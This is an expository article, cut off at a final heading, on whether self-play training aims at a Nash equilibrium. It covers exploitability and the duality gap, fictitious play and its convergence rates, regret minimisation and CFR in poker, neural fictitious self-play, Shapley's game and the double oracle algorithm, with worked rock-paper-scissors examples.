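# Nash equilibrium and exploitability as objectives of self-play training

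## What it would mean for self-play to aim at an equilibrium

Self-play trains a learner against copies of itself, its own past versions, or partners that train alongside it. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program learned to evaluate positions partly by self-play, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon used it in the 1990s, and DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go with it. Researchers have since applied it to soccer-playing agents and to language models, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field.

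Most machine learning minimises a loss chosen in advance, which measures how badly the learner does on a fixed task. In self-play the task changes because each player's opponents are also learning, so a strategy that won last week may lose this week without changing. It is therefore unclear what the process as a whole aims at. A common proposal from game theory is that it aims at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Equivalently, it aims at zero exploitability, where exploitability measures how much the players could still gain from such changes. Whether the proposal is right depends a good deal on what "aims at" means, and the possible meanings are hard to tell apart without some game theory.

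### Strategies and best responses

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A pure strategy fixes what a player does in every situation that can arise; rock-paper-scissors has three of them. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and the player draws one at random according to those probabilities. Payoffs then become expected payoffs, which are averages over the draws. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards) call a strategy a "policy" and a payoff a "return".

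In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two payoffs add up to zero. Chess, Go and two-player poker are examples. A general-sum game has no such restriction, so both players can lose, as two drivers do when they meet at a crossroads and neither stops.

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against fixed strategies of the other players. A mixed strategy earns the weighted average of what its pure strategies earn, so it can never do better than the best of them, and at least one best response is always a pure strategy. Finding a best response is a single-player problem, because opponents with fixed strategies are part of the environment. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) builds on this by freezing one policy and using standard reinforcement learning to search for a best response to it.

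### Nash equilibrium and the minimax guarantee

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved in about a page that every finite game, with any number of players, has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize over their pure strategies. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gave a second proof that is more relevant to learning. It uses a rule for adjusting strategies, in which each player shifts probability towards the pure strategies that would currently earn more than the player's mix does. The sets of strategies that this rule leaves unchanged are exactly the equilibria, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists. The rule resembles a training algorithm, but the proof gives no reason to think that players who apply it repeatedly will reach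 an equilibrium.

In two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium has a second property, which accounts for most of its appeal. Suppose the first player wants protection against the worst possible opponent. Write u(x, y) for the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses x and the second uses y. By choosing x well, the first player can secure the largest worst-case payoff. By choosing y well, the second player can hold the first down to the smallest best-case payoff. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, with mixed strategies, these two numbers coincide:

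max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)]

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee equals the lowest the opponent can hold them to. This is the minimax theorem, and the common number is the value of the game, v. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, every pure strategy has a worst case of −1. The uniform mix, which plays each option a third of the time, has a worst case of 0, which is the value of the game.

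Equilibrium strategies are exactly the ones that achieve these guarantees. To see that they achieve them, suppose (x, y) is an equilibrium that pays the first player v. Since y is a best response to x, the first player gets at least v by playing x, whatever the opponent does. Since x is a best response to y, the first player can get at most v against y. Now suppose (x′, y′) is another equilibrium, which pays v′. When x meets y′, the first player gets at least v and at most v′. When x′ meets y, the first player gets at least v′ and at most v. Hence v and v′ are equal, and (x, y′) is also an equilibrium. Nash called this ability to combine strategies from different equilibria interchangeability, and noted that two-person zero-sum games always have it.

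This is about as much as the designer of a game-playing program could ask for, because the designer doesn't have to predict who the opponent will be or which equilibrium the opponent has in mind. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the developers of the poker program DeepStack, explains that in practice a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes both positions equally often cannot lose on average against anyone.

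The guarantee sets only a minimum expected payoff. Against someone who always plays rock, the uniform mix breaks even on average, although paper would win every round. The guarantee is also limited to two-player zero-sum games. In one of Nash's own examples, two players each earn 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they do not, so if they prepare for different equilibria, both lose 10. The guarantee can also fail with three players, even when all payoffs sum to zero, because, as Schmid observes, any general-sum game becomes zero-sum with the addition of a dummy player who has no moves and whose payoff offsets the total of the others.

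### Duality gap and exploitability

Training seldom lands exactly on an equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far off it is. Let uᵢ be what player i earns at present, and let bᵢ be the most that player i could earn by switching to a best response while everyone else stays put. The difference bᵢ − uᵢ is never negative, and it is player i's incentive to switch. The duality gap adds up these incentives, and exploitability divides the sum by the number of players n:

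duality gap = (b₁ − u₁) + (b₂ − u₂) + … + (bₙ − uₙ)

exploitability = duality gap / n

The gap and exploitability are both zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, u₁ and u₂ cancel, so the gap is b₁ + b₂ and exploitability is half of that. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, interpret exploitability as the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who takes each seat half of the time.

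The gap also measures how much of their best guarantees the two players lose in total. If v is the value of the game, then b₁ + b₂ = (b₁ − v) + (b₂ + v). The first term is how far the second player's strategy falls short of the best guarantee available to that player, and the second term is the same shortfall for the first player. Neither term can be negative, so the gap is zero only when both players' strategies achieve their best guarantees.

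Rock-paper-scissors shows the numbers at work. Suppose both players always play rock. Either could switch to paper and earn 1, so the gap is 2 and exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game. Suppose instead that both play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Against this mix:

- rock beats scissors and loses to paper, and earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1;
- paper beats rock and loses to scissors, and earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3;
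- scissors beats paper and loses to rock, and earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

Paper is the best response, and each player could gain 0.3 by switching to it. The gap is the sum of the two gains, 0.6, and exploitability is their average, 0.3. Against the uniform mix, rock, paper and scissors each earn 0, so every mixture of them also earns 0.

| Both players use | Payoff of a best response | Duality gap | Exploitability | Payoff against oneself |
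|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Uniform mix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column poses a problem for self-play. In a symmetric zero-sum game, exchanging the two players reverses the sign of the result, so every strategy, from the worst to the equilibrium, must score zero on average against a copy of itself. A program's average result against itself therefore doesn't show whether the program is getting better.

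Comparing each version with the one before does not help much either. A learner that starts at "always rock" and repeatedly adopts a best response to its latest copy moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each new version beats the previous one by the largest possible margin, which looks like steady improvement, but exploitability stays at 1.

Papers use different names and definitions here, so a reader who compares figures across them can easily be wrong by a factor of two. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for research on games, divides the sum of the players' gains from deviating by n, the number of players. Schmid, Rudolph and colleagues, and Fan and Farina, in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also divide by n. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum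 Games* (2022) uses "exploitability" for the undivided sum, which *Easy as ABCs* (2024) calls "total exploitability" and other papers call NashConv. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives each player a separate figure, measured from the value of the game. If two players always play rock, the divided sum is 1, the undivided sum is 2, and each player's separate figure is 1. Units also differ in poker, where some authors report results in thousandths of a blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, as *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) points out.

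Because exploitability is an average, it can also understate one player's incentive to deviate. If one player always plays rock and the other plays the uniform mix, the rock player can gain nothing by deviating and the other can gain 1, so exploitability is 0.5. Fan and Farina note that in an n-player game with exploitability ε, a single player's incentive can be as large as n times ε.

### Four meanings of "objective"

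"Self-play aims at a Nash equilibrium" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one often gives little support to the others.

In nearly every self-play method, each player's update improves its own expected payoff against the opponents it currently faces, sometimes with extra terms that keep the strategy from changing too fast. Rudolph and colleagues point out that a player can only optimise expected payoff directly against a particular opponent or distribution of opponents. If the opponent changes, so does the function to maximise. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) therefore treat each possible opponent as a separate objective. They write that self-play "poses and masters a sequence of objectives", and they find no single objective that anybody specified beforehand. The update doesn't use exploitability, because computing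 that would require a best response, and the player only takes a step towards a higher payoff.

"Objective" can also mean a quantity that the joint process reduces, whether or not any player is trying to reduce it. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function if it falls along every path until the process comes to rest. In what Balduzzi and colleagues call a transitive game, each agent has a rating f, and the result of a match is the difference f(v) − f(w). An agent can do better against a given opponent only by raising its own rating, so every successful update raises f. The quantity −f therefore falls, and self-play behaves like ordinary optimisation. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts at rock and keeps switching to whatever beats its latest copy is back at rock after three updates. Any quantity that depends only on its strategy is then back at its starting value,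 so it cannot have fallen at every step. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is a sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they add that few games are purely one or the other. How closely self-play resembles minimising a loss therefore depends partly on the game.

A third reading is that self-play ends at an equilibrium. Schmid considers two players who at each step adopt a best response to the other's previous strategy, and shows that if their strategies ever stop changing, they form a Nash equilibrium, because each is then a best response to the other. Sources differ somewhat on when the strategies do stop changing. *Reinforcement Learning* states that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess, where both players see the whole position, and that it may cycle in games of hidden information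 or general-sum games. Schmid gives a counterexample with perfect information. A best response has to be good only in positions that the current opponent actually brings about, and it may play badly elsewhere. The opponent then switches to a line of play that the player has neglected, the player fixes that line but neglects the old one, and the two can cycle forever. The players do converge if their best responses must also be good in positions that the current opponent avoids. The statement in *Reinforcement Learning* therefore seems right for methods that meet this extra condition and too strong for those that don't.

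Methods also differ in which strategy is supposed to converge to an equilibrium. In some, it is the last iterate, the strategy a player holds when training stops. In others, it is the average strategy, a mixture of all the strategies the player used during training, which can approach an equilibrium even while the individual strategies keep cycling.

Finally, "objective" can mean the standard by which designers judge the result. In two-player zero-sum games of hidden information, the widely accepted standard is low exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues describe pursuing minimax guarantees as the standard way to deal with not knowing one's opponents, and *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its trained policies by exploitability. People choose this standard, and it can be a good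 choice even if the training process has no tendency to satisfy it.

An equilibrium may not always be the best objective for self-play. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that resigns every game. Both lose to a worst-case opponent, so they have the same exploitability, even though the first is clearly better. Balduzzi and colleagues want a population of agents varied enough to take advantage of weak opponents, against whom an equilibrium strategy might only tie. In support of aiming at an equilibrium, Rudolph and colleagues report that in complex games, even agents with low but positive exploitability tend to beat opponents reliably in practice. This is an observation about the games people have tried and does not follow from the definition of exploitability.

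### Four questions to put to a self-play method

When researchers say that a method "finds equilibria", they may mean that its fixed points are equilibria, that exploitability fell in their experiments, or only that they hope it will produce a policy that is hard to beat.

1. **What does each player's update improve?** The answer is in the algorithm itself: the payoff it uses, the opponents it samples, and any penalty it adds.
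2. **Where does the process end?** It may reach an equilibrium, stop somewhere else, or never stop. A proof of convergence needs checking for whether it covers the last iterate or the average, and for which class of games.
3. **Does exploitability fall along the way?** A process can end at an equilibrium after long stretches in which its players become easier to beat. Only if exploitability falls steadily does it play the part that a loss plays elsewhere in machine learning.
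4. **Can anyone measure it?** An exact figure requires an exact best response, and in general that means going through the entire game.

For large games, the last of the four questions may be the most serious. By Schmid's count, Leduc poker, a toy version that researchers use for testing, has 1,398 situations in which a player may have to act. Situations that the player cannot tell apart count as one. No-limit Texas hold'em, in the form used at the annual computer poker competition, has about 6 × 10¹⁶¹. Exploitability is well defined in both games, but nobody can compute it exactly in the larger one by going through every situation.

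Researchers who face a game of that size can train an opponent against the frozen policy. This opponent's winnings are a lower bound on what a true best response would win, so a poor result for the opponent may mean that the policy is strong or that the opponent was badly trained. Researchers can also play matches against a fixed program, which Fan and Farina describe as common practice in large games. Matches are easy to run, but their results can mislead. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the mix (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) wins an average of 0.1 per round and the uniform mix breaks even on average, so a ranking by match results would place the exploitable strategy above the equilibrium.

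## Fictitious play and regret minimisation

Two players who each adopt a best response to the other's latest strategy can cycle forever in rock-paper-scissors. In 1949 George W. Brown of the RAND Corporation proposed that each player instead respond to everything the opponent has done so far, a method called fictitious play. He published it more widely in 1951. The method is simple enough to work through by hand, and mathematicians now know a good deal about where it ends up and how long it takes.

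### Brown's rule

Let x̄(t) be the first player's average strategy after t rounds, meaning the fraction of rounds in which that player used each pure strategy, and let ȳ(t) be the same for the second player. In round t + 1 the first player picks i(t+1), a pure best response to ȳ(t), and the second picks j(t+1), a pure best response to x̄(t). Both averages then move a little towards the new choices:

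x̄(t+1) = [t/(t+1)] · x̄(t) + [1/(t+1)] · i(t+1)

ȳ(t+1) = [t/(t+1)] · ȳ(t) + [1/(t+1)] · j(t+1)

Most textbooks present this simultaneous version, but Brown's players took turns, as Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*. The second player responded to an average that already included the first player's new move. The order of updates can matter outside zero-sum games. If two players want to match each other's choice and start out mismatched, simultaneous updates make both switch at once, and they mismatch again. Berger proves that players who take turns always settle on a pure equilibrium in a large class of games where a single function rises whenever either player improves its own payoff, but he had no such proof for simultaneous updates.

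In rock-paper-scissors, a player can find the best response by scoring each option by the total it would have earned against all of the opponent's past moves, then choosing the option with the highest score. Suppose both players break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, so that they always make the same choice. Both open with rock, which gives paper a score of 1 and scissors −1, so both switch to paper. Each round of paper adds 1 to the score for scissors and subtracts 1 from the score for rock. Paper and scissors are tied after round 3, so both players stay with paper, but after round 4 scissors leads by 2 to 1 and both switch to scissors.

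| Rounds | Both play | Length of run | Scores afterwards (rock, paper, scissors) | Duality gap of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 3 | −3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 5–9 | Scissors | 5 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.44 |
| 10–16 | Rock | 7 | 2, 3, −5 | 0.38 |
| 17–25 | Paper | 9 | −7, 3, 4 | 0.32 |
| 26–36 | Scissors | 11 | 4, −8, 4 | 0.22 |

Each run is two rounds longer than the last, and Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives exact formulas for the counts and scores. After n runs the players have completed t = n² rounds, so the latest run makes up only about 2/√t of the history. Each new run therefore changes the average less, and the average approaches the uniform mix. Because both players make the same choices in a symmetric game, the duality gap of the averages is twice the highest score divided by t. At the end of every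 third run it is exactly 4/(3√t).

Each player's update therefore improves its payoff against the opponent's past play, and neither player computes an equilibrium. A player's current action never settles, and because it is always pure, it is as exploitable on its own as "always rock". Only the average approaches equilibrium, and not steadily. The duality gap falls from 0.44 to 0.27 between rounds 9 and 15, but in round 16 paper takes the lead and the gap jumps to 0.38. The gap is therefore not a Lyapunov function for Brown's rule, although it behaves better in a continuous-time version of fictitious play.

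### Robinson's theorem

Brown conjectured that the averages would always converge to the value of the game. Robinson (1951) proved this in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* for every finite two-player zero-sum game, regardless of how the players break ties or whether they move simultaneously or in turn. She added that taking turns seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

Her proof works by induction on the size of the game. It divides the play into long windows of equal length and tracks the cumulative gap, which is the duality gap multiplied by t. If some pure strategy is never a best response during a window, deleting it would change nothing in that window, so the players are in effect playing a smaller game. The theorem already holds for that game, so the cumulative gap can grow only slightly. If every pure strategy is a best response at some moment in the window, all the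 scores must have come close together, and the cumulative gap at the end of the window is at most four times the window's length times the largest payoff. After the last window of this second kind, the cumulative gap grows only slowly from that fixed bound, so dividing it by t shows that the duality gap becomes arbitrarily small as t grows.

Robinson proved that the average strategies converge to the set of equilibria. This is weaker than "converges to a Nash equilibrium" read literally, because the average may never settle on a single equilibrium. Suppose a row player chooses between two rows that pay (1, 0, ¼) and (0, 1, ¼) against the opponent's three columns. The value is ¼, and the row player can guarantee it by choosing the first row with any probability from ¼ to ¾. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves that in games of this kind, if the average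 starts outside the equilibrium set, it never converges to a single equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule. This doesn't matter if the goal is low exploitability, because exploitability still tends to zero.

### How slow fictitious play can be

Robinson's argument also gives a convergence rate. Daskalakis and Pan (2014) explain in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* that unrolling the induction bounds the gap after t rounds by a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the numbers of pure strategies of the two players. For a 10-by-10 game, this is a constant times t^(−1/18). Ignoring the constant, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after 10³⁶ rounds.

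Few people believed that fictitious play was so slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. He had some reason to think so, since closely related learning methods achieve that rate and the continuous-time version of fictitious play is faster still, at 1/t. The conjecture stood for more than fifty years before researchers refuted it in three stages.

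Daskalakis and Pan used a very simple game, in which the row player earns 1 if both players name the same number from 1 to n and 0 otherwise. They showed that fictitious play can converge at a rate of only t^(−1/n) in this game. But the players constantly face ties between best responses, and the proof relies on breaking each tie in the most damaging way, with a rule that changes over time. Their simulations with random tie-breaking suggested a rate of t^(−1/2), and in 2021 Jacob Abernethy, Kevin Lai and Andre Wibisono proved that rate for this game when each player breaks ties by a fixed order. It therefore remained possible that fictitious play was slow only under worst-case tie-breaking.

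Wang ruled that out with a 10-by-10 game in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/3). Nine of the ten actions form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long stretch, moves to the next, and eventually returns to the first. Progress in one copy undoes some of the progress in the others.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that no fixed polynomial rate holds for every game. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/k), again with no ties after the first round. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and formalised the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

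The highest score is called the height. In a symmetric game, the gap is twice the height divided by t, so convergence is slower when the height grows faster. The height never falls, because an action scores zero against itself, and it can rise only when the players switch actions. In rock-paper-scissors, the players repeat each action for increasingly long runs, so switches become rarer. A phase is one cycle through the three actions. Phase q takes a number of rounds proportional to q and raises the height by a fixed amount. After q phases, the height is therefore proportional to q and the elapsed time t is proportional to q², so the gap is of order 1/q, or t^(−1/2).

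To slow this down, Abernethy and colleagues add actions that send play back to an earlier phase, where the runs are shorter and switches more frequent. The first enlargement goes as follows:

1. In stage q, the players run through rock-paper-scissors phases q to 2q − 1. This takes a number of rounds proportional to q² and raises the height by an amount proportional to q.
2. A new "endpoint" action, whose payoffs keep its score just below the leader's until phase 2q − 1 is over, then becomes the best response for a single round.
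3. Two groups of "reset" actions take over. The first group lowers all the old scores, and the second raises them again until the differences between rock, paper and scissors are what they were at the start of phase q + 1. The height stays where it is.
4. Stage q + 1 begins from there, and the players go through mostly the same phases again from a greater height.

After q stages the height is proportional to q² and the elapsed time t to q³, so the gap is again of order 1/q, which now equals t^(−1/3). The enlarged game has the properties the step needs, so the step can be applied to it again, and each repetition adds one to k. All the payoffs are fixed before play begins, and the players only choose best responses.

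The cost of a given accuracy grows very quickly with k. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 takes 100ᵏ rounds:

| k | Actions per player | Gap after t rounds | Rounds to reach a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 10⁶ |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |

Mathematicians built these games to make fictitious play slow, but Daskalakis and Pan's simulations on games with random payoffs were consistent with Karlin's rate. Abernethy and colleagues leave open which properties of a game ensure that rate, and whether convergence without ties can be as slow as Robinson's bound allows. Fictitious play does converge to equilibrium on the 76-action game, but no computer could run it long enough to get close, so a proof of convergence can be of little practical use by itself.

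*Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) tries to minimise the gap directly, replacing Brown's step of 1/(t+1) with whatever step towards the two best responses makes the gap smallest. In rock-paper-scissors this can soon get stuck. From "always rock", the best step leads to a mix of one-third rock and two-thirds paper, against which paper and scissors tie as best responses. If the tie-breaking rule picks paper, any further step widens the gap, so the best step is zero. Markakis and Santorinaios therefore impose a small minimum step, and they prove that the gap then shrinks at a rate of 1/t, with a constant that depends on the game. Their method explicitly aims for low exploitability, but choosing the step requires the payoff matrix and both players' strategies, so it is a procedure for solving a game that neither player could carry out alone.

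### Regret

Another weakness of fictitious play is that an opponent who knows the rule can predict every move, and so wins every round of rock-paper-scissors. Yet whatever moves the opponent made, the player would have at least broken even by sticking to the best of the three options throughout.

Regret measures this kind of loss. After T rounds, a player's regret is the total payoff that the best single strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus the player's own total payoff. The victim above has an average regret of at least 1 per round. A regret-minimising method guarantees that average regret tends to zero whatever the opponent does. The best-known example in this field is regret matching, which David Blackwell's 1956 work made possible. It plays each action with a probability proportional to its regret so far, and ignores actions with negative regret. After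 round 9 in the table of runs, the regrets of rock, paper and scissors are 2, −4 and 2 (they equal the scores because the players have tied every round). Fictitious play would choose rock, while regret matching would choose rock or scissors with equal probability.

Regret says nothing about equilibrium either, since it compares a player only with its own alternatives. In a two-player zero-sum game, however, it determines the duality gap exactly. Write xₜ and yₜ for the strategies in round t, x̄ and ȳ for their averages over T rounds, and u for the first player's payoff. Expected payoffs are linear, so a fixed strategy x earns T · u(x, ȳ) in total against y₁, …, y_T. The two players' regrets are therefore

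R₁ = T · [max over x of u(x, ȳ)] − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)

R₂ = Σ u(xₜ, yₜ) − T · [min over y of u(x̄, y)]

When one adds them, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel:

(R₁ + R₂) / T = [max over x of u(x, ȳ)] − [min over y of u(x̄, y)] = duality gap of (x̄, ȳ)

So the exploitability of the average strategies is the mean of the two players' average regrets. If neither average regret exceeds ε, exploitability is also at most ε, and neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, state the result as the 2ε bound.

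The identity turns a bound on regret into a bound on the gap. Blackwell's analysis shows that regret matching has regret of at most L√(nT) after T rounds, where n is the number of actions and L is the width of the payoff range. With payoffs between −1 and 1, two players who use it are certain to bring the gap down to 0.01 within 480,000 rounds in rock-paper-scissors, and within about 12 million in any game with 76 actions each, including the one on which fictitious play needs something like 10¹⁶. The self-play process is nearly the same as in fictitious play. Each player still responds to its own record of payoffs, but it spreads its choices over every action that looks promising.

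### Counterfactual regret minimisation and limit hold'em

Regret matching keeps a running total of regret for every pure strategy, and even Leduc poker, a toy game, has more than 10⁸⁶ pure strategies. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which avoids this problem by running a separate copy of regret matching at each decision point.

The difficulty is to say what an action is worth at one decision point when the rest of the strategy is changing too. CFR uses a counterfactual value. This is the expected payoff from taking the action there, weighted by the probability that the opponent and the deal of the cards would lead to that point if the player were trying to reach it. One iteration has three parts:

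1. Go through the game tree with the players' current strategies and compute the counterfactual value of every action at every decision point.
2. Add to each action's regret the difference between its value and the value of what the player currently does there.
3. Set the new strategy at each point by regret matching, and update the average strategy.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of these local regrets, counting negative ones as zero. Each copy of regret matching works only on its own local regret, which grows no faster than √T. Average regret in the whole game therefore tends to zero, and by the identity above the average strategies approach equilibrium.

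The method's best-known success came in 2015, when Bowling, Burch and colleagues, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, reported a near-equilibrium for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. That game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after removing symmetries. They used a variant called CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero so that an action that has done badly can be played again as soon as it proves useful. Their cluster of 200 machines ran 1,579 iterations in 68.5 days.

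The resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, the big blind being the larger of the two compulsory bets. Bowling and colleagues had set the threshold for success at 1 thousandth. They calculated that even a perfect opponent playing 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years could not reliably distinguish a strategy below this threshold from an exact equilibrium, because luck with the cards would outweigh the difference. The duality gap of about 2 thousandths is also the width of the range in which the value of the game is known to lie, from 87.7 to 89.7 thousandths of a big blind in the dealer's favour.

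This is the strongest evidence so far that self-play finds an equilibrium, because Bowling and colleagues computed the worst-case opponent exactly. Their method uses the structure of poker to speed up the pass through the game tree. Theory only partly explains the success, because the theorems cover the average strategy and the published exploitability is for the last iterate. The researchers also computed an average, but found it more exploitable and discarded it. They relied instead on their experimental observation that the current strategy in CFR+ tends towards zero exploitability.

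The theorem for the average would also have been a weak guarantee. Tammelin and colleagues bound what a player could gain by deviating in terms of the number of decision points, actions and iterations. For limit hold'em, the bound is about a trillion times the largest difference between any two payoffs in the game, which is too large to constrain the gain. The researchers had reason to try the method because of the proof, but they established its low exploitability by measurement.

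### Storing the average in a neural network

The table for limit hold'em took 10.9 terabytes of disk space, and a table of that kind is infeasible for much larger games. Neural networks can replace the table, but this makes past strategies harder to average. They can no longer be added up entry by entry, and averaging the weights of two networks doesn't in general produce the average of their strategies.

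Neural fictitious self-play, introduced by Johannes Heinrich and David Silver in 2016, avoids this problem by giving each player two networks. The first, the best-response network, learns an approximate best response from recent games by ordinary reinforcement learning. Whenever the player acts on this network, it stores the situation and the action in a memory that keeps a uniform random sample of its whole history. The second, the average network, learns by imitation to predict the stored actions. If it predicts them well, it reproduces the player's average strategy. During training the players mostly act on their average networks and only occasionally on their best-response networks, so each best-response network faces something close to the opponent's average strategy, as in Brown's rule. The average network is the one used after training.

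Every part of this method is approximate. Robinson's proof assumes exact best responses and an exact average, so it doesn't carry over without further conditions, and a network that imitates the average poorly may be exploitable even if the true average is not. The two networks still have separate roles. One is trained to improve its payoff and doesn't need to converge, while the other is trained only to imitate. If the method gets near an equilibrium, it does so in the imitating network. Designers have also used the idea more loosely. Markakis and Santorinaios note that fictitious self-play was one component of the system that reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft.

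### Shapley's game

Everything so far depends on the game being zero-sum. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail in a general-sum game with only three actions per player. In one version the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

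In the only equilibrium, both players mix uniformly. Suppose they start with row 1 and column 1. The column player prefers column 3 and eventually switches to it. The row player follows to row 3, the column player moves to column 2, and the row player follows to row 2. The column player then returns to column 1, the row player returns to row 1, and the cycle repeats.

Play also cycles in rock-paper-scissors, but there each run is only two rounds longer than the one before. In Shapley's game each run is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so the latest run always makes up roughly a third of the history. This is enough to keep moving the averages away from the equilibrium, so they follow a fixed loop around it and never approach it. When play is about to return to row 1 and column 1, the averages have an exploitability of about 0.14, whether after a million rounds or a billion.

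However, the players' average regret is practically zero. At that same point in the cycle, the row player has earned an average of about 0.41 per round and the column player about 0.59, and in the long run no fixed action would have earned either of them more. In a zero-sum game, exploitability would then have to be practically zero too, but the proof of that identity relies on the players' actual payoffs cancelling. They don't cancel in Shapley's game, where the players take turns winning and never land on the three cells that pay nothing to either of them, so together they earn 1 in every round. If they drew their moves independently from their average strategies, they would sometimes land on those cells and would together earn only about 0.72 per round on average. At the equilibrium they would together earn two-thirds.

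## Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past move the same weight, so early mistakes take a long time to fade from the average. The double oracle algorithm also collects best responses as it goes, but it recalculates how to mix them after each addition. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the algorithm for a robot that must cross a building while an opponent hides cameras there. The robot's pure strategies are routes, and the opponent's are camera placements. There are too many routes to list, but standard planning software quickly finds the best one for any fixed probabilities of the camera placements. McMahan and colleagues call such a procedure an oracle. They added a second oracle for the opponent, because two cameras and 100 possible positions allow 4,950 placements.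 Their algorithms were at least ten times as fast as solving the whole game at once by linear programming.

### How double oracle reaches an equilibrium

The algorithm works with a restricted game, in which the players may use only the strategies found so far.

1. Give each player a small set of pure strategies, for example one each.
2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game.
3. For each player, search the full game for a best response to the opponent's strategy in that equilibrium.
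4. If neither best response pays its player more than the restricted equilibrium does, stop. Otherwise add the best responses to the sets and go back to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, neither player can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the players are at an equilibrium of the full game. If some player's best response gives a higher payoff than the restricted equilibrium, it must be a new strategy, because no strategy already in that player's set can improve on an equilibrium of the restricted game. Each pass before the last therefore adds at least one strategy. If the players have m and n pure strategies and start with one each, the algorithm solves at most m + n − 1 restricted games.

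The proof also works for general-sum games, but computing an equilibrium of each restricted game is much harder there than in two-player zero-sum games, where linear programming does it quickly. If the oracles are exact, the best responses in step 3 also give the exact exploitability of the restricted equilibrium, so measuring its distance from equilibrium in the full game takes no extra computation.

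In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starting with rock adds paper and then scissors, the same order in which a learner that responds only to its latest copy switches moves. But double oracle keeps rock and paper when it adds scissors, so the third restricted game is the whole game, and its equilibrium plays each move with probability 1/3.

Here the algorithm needed every strategy in the game. Double oracle saves work only if some equilibrium uses a small share of them. Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Online Double Oracle*, note that in symmetric games with random payoffs, an equilibrium uses about half of the pure strategies on average, so the algorithm would help little in a huge game. It is more promising when one player has far fewer strategies than the other, because if the equilibrium is unique, neither player uses more strategies in it than the player with fewer has available.

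### Replacing the oracles with reinforcement learning

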